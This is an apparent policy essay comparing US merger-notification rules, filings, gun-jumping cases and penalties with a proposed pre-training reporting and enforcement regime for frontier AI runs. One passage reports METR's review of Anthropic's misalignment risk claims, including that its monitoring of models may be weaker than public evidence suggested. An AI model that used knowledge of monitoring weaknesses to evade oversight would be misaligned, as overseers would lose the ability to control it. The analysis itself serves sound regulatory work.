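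The Federal Trade Commission's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, the text of the rule, argues that the old form had not kept up with changes in the economy. For example, sales figures alone don't reveal when two companies that sell different products compete for data or in research. FTC staff had compared companies' initial filings with what they handed over in later investigations, and asked whether having the later material earlier would have changed the staff's decisions. The FTC also expected better filings to let it drop some investigations sooner.

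The final version was shorter than the 2023 proposal, which drew about 721 comments. The FTC dropped requirements to submit drafts, information about employees, and details of how companies preserved documents and used messaging systems. Requiring drafts might have made alterations easier to spot, but in the Emsi case the investment committee's version had already circulated, so KKR should have submitted it under the old rules.

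The FTC estimated that the new form would add an average of 68 hours to each filing, ranging from 10 hours for the simplest to 121 for a buyer whose business overlapped with the target's. It put the total cost at about $139 million a year, or roughly $40,000 a filing. The cost per filing is small compared with the price of a deal, but the agencies investigate only one deal in ten, so filers would spend most of the money describing harmless deals.

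The U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule, and a federal court in Texas vacated it on 12 February 2026. The court held that the FTC had not shown that the rule's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. Critics had asked the FTC to name illegal mergers that the old form had let through. The FTC had replied in the rule that finding them was impractical, because staff would have to investigate completed mergers instead of new ones.

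That answer is only partly convincing. Searching every completed merger would be impractical, but Wollmann used existing data to find harm from unreported deals in one industry, dialysis. The FTC could have sampled reported deals similarly. The FTC's comparison of early and late documents also covered only deals that staff had investigated, so it provided little evidence about deals they had wrongly passed over.

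On the other hand, the benefits needn't be large to cover the cost. A merger that raises prices by 5% in a market with $3 billion in yearly sales costs customers about $150 million a year. The new form would pay for itself if it helped the agencies stop one such merger each year that they would otherwise have missed, but neither side has shown whether it would.

The FTC appealed, and on 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The agencies went back to the old form, though companies may still use the new one. They then asked for public comments by 26 May 2026 in the Federal Trade Commission's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*. By then staff had reviewed more than 3,000 filings on the new form.

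The questions show where the FTC thought its case was weak. It asked which requirements cost more than they were worth, whether fewer needless second requests would make up for the extra work, and whether anyone had examples of harmful deals that had escaped close review. It also asked whether filers should disclose using AI to prepare filings and select documents. That could matter in a case like KKR's, since a company might blame a missing report on its software.

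The FTC would have been in a better position if it had tested the new questions before making them compulsory. If the law allowed, it could have assigned the longer form to a random tenth of filers for a year and compared how quickly and accurately staff sorted the filings in each group. An AI agency could do the same with parts of a pre-training report. It would learn more slowly with only about 40 notices a year, but it could ask reviewers after each case which answers they had used.

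### What a report before training could contain

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, a short paper by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, lists in detail what a developer could share before a frontier training run. Some items describe things that already exist, so an official could check them, while others are plans or forecasts.

| Item | What the agency could check before training | What it could learn only later |
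|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reservations for chips | When training actually ends |
| Expected compute | Whether the figure fits the chips and the schedule | The final total |
| Pretraining data | Samples of the data already collected | Data added or generated during the run |
| Location, owner, power supply and capacity of the cluster | All of these, from records or a visit | Changes during the run |
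| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Whether the measures exist and resist a test attack | Whether they stop a real attack |
| Expected capabilities and risks | How the developer made the forecast | Whether the forecast was right |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Whether staff and tools are in place | Whether the developer follows the plan |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Contracts and budgets | Whether the testers get the promised time |

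Belfield suggests comparing the items with each other. The length of the run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should roughly fit together, and the agency should ask questions if they don't.

Suppose a notice reports 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reserves 100,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, the cluster could perform

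100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or more than twice the reported figure. The developer may plan to use the remaining time for experiments, or may expect many interruptions. It may also be planning a larger run than it reported. An official who asks at this stage can compare the answer with what happens later.

Consistent numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all come from the same company. A developer that wanted to hide a run could understate both the compute and the number of chips. The agency would therefore need at least one outside source, such as the cloud provider's reservation records or the data centre's electricity records.

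Checking a forecast takes longer. Suppose a developer predicts a model's scores on ten tests and gives a range for each that should contain the result 80% of the time. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were sound and the tests independent, the chance of seven or more falling outside would be less than one in a thousand. Scores from one model tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance is higher. After several runs, the agency would know which developers' forecasts to trust.

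A developer could protect itself by giving very wide ranges. A forecast that a model will complete between 0% and 100% of simulated attacks can never be wrong, but it does not help officials prepare. A regulator should therefore ask for the forecast the developer used to make its own decisions.

### Asking for documents that already exist

The HSR rule on internal documents could work well for AI. Before a developer spends $140 million on a run, its executives presumably read a document explaining what they will get for the money. The agency could require that document, the scaling forecasts behind it, and any assessment senior management received of the model's risks or the cluster's security.

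This would also reduce the burden, because copying a report takes less work than writing a new one. Belfield argues that companies will already have all the information on the list, since they need it to plan a run and to meet their existing safety commitments.

A research team may exaggerate in an approval paper, since a team that wants chips will tend to promise a very capable model. The lawyers preparing a notice have a reason to predict a modest one. An agency that has both documents can at least see how much the predictions differ. If the team wrote that the model would find software flaws better than any human, and the lawyers wrote "incremental improvement", officials know to ask about the model's ability to find flaws.

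The American rule covers documents prepared by or for officers and directors, but much of what an AI company knows may be in messages between researchers and in automatically updated charts. Requiring companies to submit all of it would overwhelm a small agency. A better rule would cover whatever the people who approved the run had read, plus the latest forecasts and risk assessments from the team leading it.

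The rule should also require developers to submit the version of each document that the decision-makers saw, with later changes marked. According to DOJ, KKR's staff altered documents after executives had read them and before the firm filed them. If a developer had to submit each file's edit history, the agency could easily find a deleted section on cyberattacks, for example. A developer that lawfully withholds part of a document should say what it removed and why, as HSR filers must.

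A recent review of an AI company's safety claims illustrates how much omitted material can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

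Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it, so the omission is not evidence of bad faith. This was also a single review, and it covered existing models rather than a planned run. But the omitted examples were relevant to whether the safeguards would still work once models became more capable, which is what an agency reviewing the next training run would most need to know.

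### Signatures, secrecy and whistleblowers

HSR filers certify their forms under penalty of perjury, and individuals have occasionally paid penalties for inaccurate filings. In the Blackstone case, the partner who certified the filing paid $50,000 himself. DOJ alleges that some KKR executives signed without reviewing the complete final filing, so a signature alone doesn't ensure that anyone has checked it.

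An AI rule could make the signature more useful by having different people certify different parts of the filing. The head of security would certify the description of the safeguards, and the head of the training run would certify the compute estimate and the data. A chief executive who signed for everything could later plausibly claim not to have understood the details. Nobody can promise that a forecast is correct, but the signer could certify that it is the company's honest current estimate and that the company has no substantially different internal forecast.

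Developers will write more openly if competitors can't read their reports. Merger filings are exempt from freedom of information requests, and a similar exemption would suit most of a pre-training report. Belfield proposes that a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, but tell only the government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. Some facts may be hard to keep secret anyway. Belfield notes that satellite images can reveal the power supply of a very large data centre.

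Complete secrecy would remove a useful check, since the European cases often depended on outsiders who could contradict the company. Once the model was released, an agency could publish the capabilities the developer had expected and the testing time it had promised. Outside testers could then say whether they got the full six weeks, and researchers could compare the forecast with the model.

Government files also need protection, because an agency that held descriptions of every leading developer's weak points would be a valuable target for spies. Officials could read the most sensitive security details at the company's offices and keep only their own conclusions.

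Employees are the best substitute for outsiders, because they can see what a company has left out. The subordinate who allegedly deleted the row from the Emsi chart knew about the change two years before DOJ did. American law gives such employees little specific protection. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects people who report crimes such as price-fixing, but not those who report an ordinary incomplete merger filing.

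California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger or a violation of the act, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster might not qualify, but would be the first to notice that a run was using twice the reported compute. The engineer might also have no reason to think the model dangerous. A law on pre-training reports should therefore protect anyone, including a contractor, who tells the agency about a notice they reasonably believe is false or incomplete. They should not have to show that the run could cause a catastrophe.

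## How are missing filings and early starts found and punished?

An agency can question a filing that looks incomplete, but if a company doesn't file at all, staff first have to find out that the deal exists. Early starts are also hard to detect, because the agency knows about the deal but can't watch what the companies do while they're supposed to be waiting.

### How agencies hear of unreported deals

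Staff at the merger agencies read the business press and public companies' reports to investors. Customers sometimes complain, as they did after Hearst bought its competitor, but often only after prices have gone up. Competitors complain too, but they may prefer to keep quiet because a merger that raises prices usually helps them.

An unreported deal can also come to light when the same company proposes a new one. In July 2026 Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay $12 million, at the time the largest penalty for failing to make an HSR filing. According to Cooley, the FTC alleged that they had split the payment into a purchase price below the filing threshold and a separate investment in the seller. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty* reports that the FTC found out while investigating a different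 deal, in which it had issued a second request. A company that never proposes another large deal is much less likely to be caught this way.

Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that companies have a reason to be careful about what they announce, because the agencies can still challenge deals that are exempt from filing.

### Deals that nobody announced

*A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) tests whether companies avoid publicity for this reason. When an American public company buys a business for 10% or more of its own total assets, it must publish an Item 2 report within four business days of closing. A purchase at 9.9% of assets should closely resemble one at 10.1%, except that the agencies can read about the larger one. Mergers within one industry are the most likely to draw an investigation, so if companies worry about the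 agencies reading these reports, such mergers should be less common just above 10% than just below it.

The study covered 7,286 deals from 2002 to 2016 that were too small for an HSR filing, with an average price of about $20 million. At the 10% line, the share of deals with an Item 2 report jumped from 37% to 71%, and the share between companies in the same industry fell from 42% to 31%. (Most of the reports below the line are there because the database misstates the buyer's assets.) Dividing the fall by the jump gives

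11 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.32

Where the 10% line determines whether a report appears, having to publish one lowers the same-industry share by about 32 percentage points. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of up to 43 points.

Among larger deals, which the agencies learn about from HSR filings anyway, the same-industry share didn't drop at the line. If the cost of writing the report had caused the drop, the share should have dropped among these deals too. Barrios and Wollmann (2023) estimate in an online appendix that the reports deterred 212–362 same-industry mergers over the 15 years, or around 20 a year.

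Companies don't have to announce acquisitions below the 10% line. To estimate how often they stay silent, Barrios and Wollmann used the cash flow statement, where a public company must report the total cash it spent on acquisitions each year, even if it names none of them. Suppose Larch's statement shows $200 million, and the main commercial database of mergers lists two Larch purchases, for $50 million and $90 million. Larch spent the other $60 million on companies it didn't announce. Across all public companies, the 2022 version of the paper estimated such purchases at $2.3 trillion, about 30% of mergers by value. The published version, Barrios and Wollmann (2024), lowered the total to $1.85 trillion.

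Most of these deals were probably too small to need an HSR filing, so they are not missing filings. A company may also leave a small purchase unannounced because no investor would care. But the appendix has stronger evidence from the dialysis industry. Medicare's ownership records list some clinic purchases that left no trace in search engines, news archives, merger databases or the companies' own websites. Those records come out several years late, so an agency that depends on public sources would have missed these deals.

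### Two cases of gun jumping

In July 2021 Verdun, an oil producer, agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. Verdun's sister company XCL was to take over EP's wells in Utah's Uinta Basin, where XCL and EP were two of the four significant producers, according to the case documents in the Federal Register (2025).

The buyers had made immediate control over EP's drilling a condition of their bid. On the afternoon the companies signed, an EP executive asked XCL to approve a list of changes beginning "Shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close", according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025). Fracs fracture rock to get oil out of a new well. The companies knew that EP would then have too little oil for its customers, and XCL agreed to bear the cost. XCL's staff then dealt with those customers directly. EP also needed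 approval for spending above $250,000, and Verdun told it to raise prices in some of its Texas contracts.

XCL let EP resume drilling in mid-August, once the companies realised that the FTC would investigate, but the rest of the conduct continued until late October. The Department of Justice (DOJ) counted 94 days of violation. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.7 million, about 0.4% of the purchase price. EP, the seller, paid half. DOJ's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty* describes the penalty as a record for gun jumping. The previous notable case, against Legends Hospitality a few months earlier, ended in a $3.5 million settlement (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

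In December 2014 Altice, a European telecoms group, agreed to buy the operator PT Portugal for €7.4 billion, under a contract that gave it a veto over parts of PT Portugal's ordinary business. Before the European Commission cleared the deal in April 2015, Altice gave instructions on a marketing campaign and received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. The Commission first heard of contacts between the two companies from press reports. In 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for carrying out the deal before clearance. The EU courts later reduced the total to about €115 million, or 1.6% of the purchase price.

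Both buyers took control through the purchase contract before their deals closed. This kind of gun jumping is hard to define because a buyer may lawfully stop a seller from wasting assets before closing. American officials decide case by case, looking at whether the buyer controls ordinary business decisions, takes on the target's contracts, gets sensitive information or shares in its profits and losses.

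### What a year of violation costs

The maximum HSR penalty is $53,088 a day for each violation. It normally rises with inflation, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025 (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). A full year comes to

365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million

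That is 2.2% of the price of the $900 million pump merger and 0.2% of a $10 billion deal. The buyer and the seller can each owe that amount, but settlements are usually well below the maximum. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and FTC Extract Record $12 Million in Civil Penalties* reports that in the Edwards case, the agencies could have sought about $77 million for 721 days and settled for roughly 16% of that.

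If Larch expected to save $40 million a year by combining its factories with Tern's, it could close a year early, pay the maximum fine for both companies and still come out slightly ahead. Companies still file for about 2,000 deals a year, partly because of the fine but also because a $900 million merger is almost impossible to hide, the agencies can sue to break it up, and a settlement can bring years of supervision (ten, in the XCL case). A training run is much easier to hide, so lawmakers can't expect the same compliance from an AI law that copies the HSR penalty.

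### When does a training run start?

The law has to define an early start before an agency can punish one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers developers that have "initiated" training, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't explain in its summary when training counts as initiated.

The law could define the start of training as the first full-scale step, when the software first adjusts the parameters of the full-size model on the main cluster. Training software normally records the time of each step, so an official could check the date afterwards. But a developer could train for a month on a fifth of the cluster, or begin with a smaller network and enlarge it, and argue that full-scale training hadn't begun.

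Counting every trial run would prevent this but cause a worse problem. Developers use small runs to forecast how a large model will perform, and short full-size runs to find faulty chips. If they had to file and wait before any of these runs, they would be writing the notice without the information it should contain.

A better test is whether the developer keeps the trained weights. Training would start with the first parameter update that stays in a model the developer expects to exceed the threshold, whatever the size of the cluster. A trial run would be exempt if the developer deleted the weights afterwards. The exemption could end at 1% of the planned compute, to stop a long "trial" from becoming the real run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the 100,000 chips used in earlier examples, 1% is about seven hours of training.

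The same test applies to continued training. Suppose a developer finished a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 10²⁶ threshold, and a year later plans to add 4 × 10²⁵. It would have to file before the first new update, even though the total won't pass the threshold until halfway through the added training. If it had planned to add only 10²⁵ and then decided to continue, it would have to file and wait before crossing the threshold.

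Generating synthetic data shouldn't count as starting a training run, even where the compute counts toward the run's total, because it produces no new weights that someone could steal.

This definition is more precise than the American test for gun jumping. Officials wouldn't have to weigh several signs of control, although they would still need the developer's logs to find the date.

### Who outside the company could notice?

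Apart from the developer's own staff, these are the people most likely to notice an unreported run:

| Observer | What they might notice | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips reserved, hours used and network traffic | Runs in a developer's own data centre |
| Chip supplier | Who bought a large cluster | How the buyer uses it, and chips that developers design themselves |
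| Electricity company | A steady load of 100 megawatts or more | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users |
| Competitors | Rumours from recruits and shared suppliers | The compute and the exact dates |
| Outside researchers | Signs of a released model's size in its speed, price and abilities | Models that stay inside the company |

Competitors may be more useful for detecting violations in AI than in mergers. A company that has waited 30 days to start its own run gains nothing when a rival skips the wait, so it has a good reason to report what it hears. But its information would often be second-hand, and it might exaggerate.

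Later notices could also help expose unreported runs, as the second deal did in the Edwards case. If each notice had to give the model's history, a developer that built on an unreported base model would have to reveal it or lie about it. This would catch nothing until the next reportable run, when the unreported model might already be a year old.

### Reports from cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers secure AI systems and act against customers who break the rules, in addition to the record-keeping and verification described earlier. Much of this relies on information providers already have.

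Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to estimate the most computation it could have done. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A customer that has used 10 million chip-hours can't have completed such a run with that provider.

Network traffic gives some idea of what the chips were doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. A provider can often tell pretraining from serving without reading the customer's code or data.

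The traffic appears only once training has begun, but the customer reserves the chips earlier. If a provider reported that a customer had reserved 70 million chip-hours and the agency had no notice from that customer, an official could call the customer before the run started. The customer might only be planning to serve a popular model, so the report alone would not be evidence of a violation.

Reinforcement learning makes the traffic harder to interpret, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving users. A developer could also divide this work among several providers, none of which would see a reportable amount. Providers would therefore have to report at a level well below the threshold for developers. The agency would then have to add up each customer's use across providers, much as the HSR rules add up linked purchases. Foreign providers would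 be outside the system unless their governments joined it, which is why the paper argues for international rules.

Providers are also reluctant to report a customer spending $140 million. Merger law handles a similar conflict by making the seller file as well as the buyer. In the XCL case, the seller, EP, paid half the penalty even though the buyers were the ones who took control. An AI law could require a provider to see the agency's receipt for a pre-training report before handing over a cluster large enough for a reportable run. A customer with no reportable run would sign a statement saying so. The provider would be liable if it ignored the rule, but not if the customer lied.

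Reports from cloud providers don't work well as a check on developers that own their data centres. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own facilities, so the report would come from the same company that had failed to file. Even a developer that rents may not be independent of its cloud provider. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic.

For these companies, the agency could borrow the method that Barrios and Wollmann used on cash flow statements. Biden's order had required owners to report large clusters. The agency could use a similar register to work out how much computation each developer could do in a year, then subtract what the developer had accounted for. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the developer reported 5 × 10²⁶ for training runs, 4 × 10²⁶ for serving users and 2 × 10²⁶ for experiments, 1.6 × 10²⁶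 would be left. Faults and idle time could explain that remainder, but officials would have a reason to ask for the logs because it is also enough for an unreported frontier run.

A dishonest developer could still label a training run as "serving users". Random inspections of the logs would make that riskier, and so would comparing the amount of computing labelled this way with the company's actual number of users.

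### Penalties compared with the cost of a run

The table compares the maximum penalties in several AI laws and bills with the $140 million computing cost of a 10²⁶ run. The figures for daily penalties are totals for one violation lasting 29 days, which is how long that run would take on 100,000 chips.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of the run's computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| HSR Act, for comparison | $53,088 a day | 1% |
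| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.7% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.7%, then 2% |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | 10%, then 30% |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, ordinary duties | $1 million a day | 21% |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, emergency orders | $10 million a day | 207% |

SB 1047 reserved its percentage penalties for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The EU AI Act instead bases fines on company size, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, more than ten times the cost of the run.

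The state penalties don't yet apply to failure to report a training run, but they are the obvious starting point for a legislature that adds this duty, and they are too low. California's maximum is less than the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for six hours. Even a fine of $1 million a day is only about a fifth of the idle cluster's daily cost, so a developer that hadn't planned for a waiting period would save money by starting early and paying the fine.

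The chance of escaping detection reduces the deterrent further. If officials discover one unreported run in four, a penalty of $29 million costs the developer about $7 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $120 million to outweigh a gain of $30 million from skipping the wait.

A legislature could increase the total penalty without raising the daily rate by counting every day until the developer files, instead of stopping when training ends. The antitrust agencies counted 721 days against Edwards and Genesis in this way. At $1 million a day, a developer that hid a run for a year would owe up to $365 million, while one that came forward after a week would owe at most $7 million. The FTC usually seeks no penalty for a first accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly. The same leniency would suit a developer whose run turned out larger than it had honestly estimated.

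The agency could also forbid the developer to use or release the model until the required review was complete. Losing its best model would hurt even a small company that can't pay $365 million, and a rich company couldn't pay to avoid the ban. This remedy is easier to apply than breaking up a completed merger, though it would do nothing about weights that someone had already copied.
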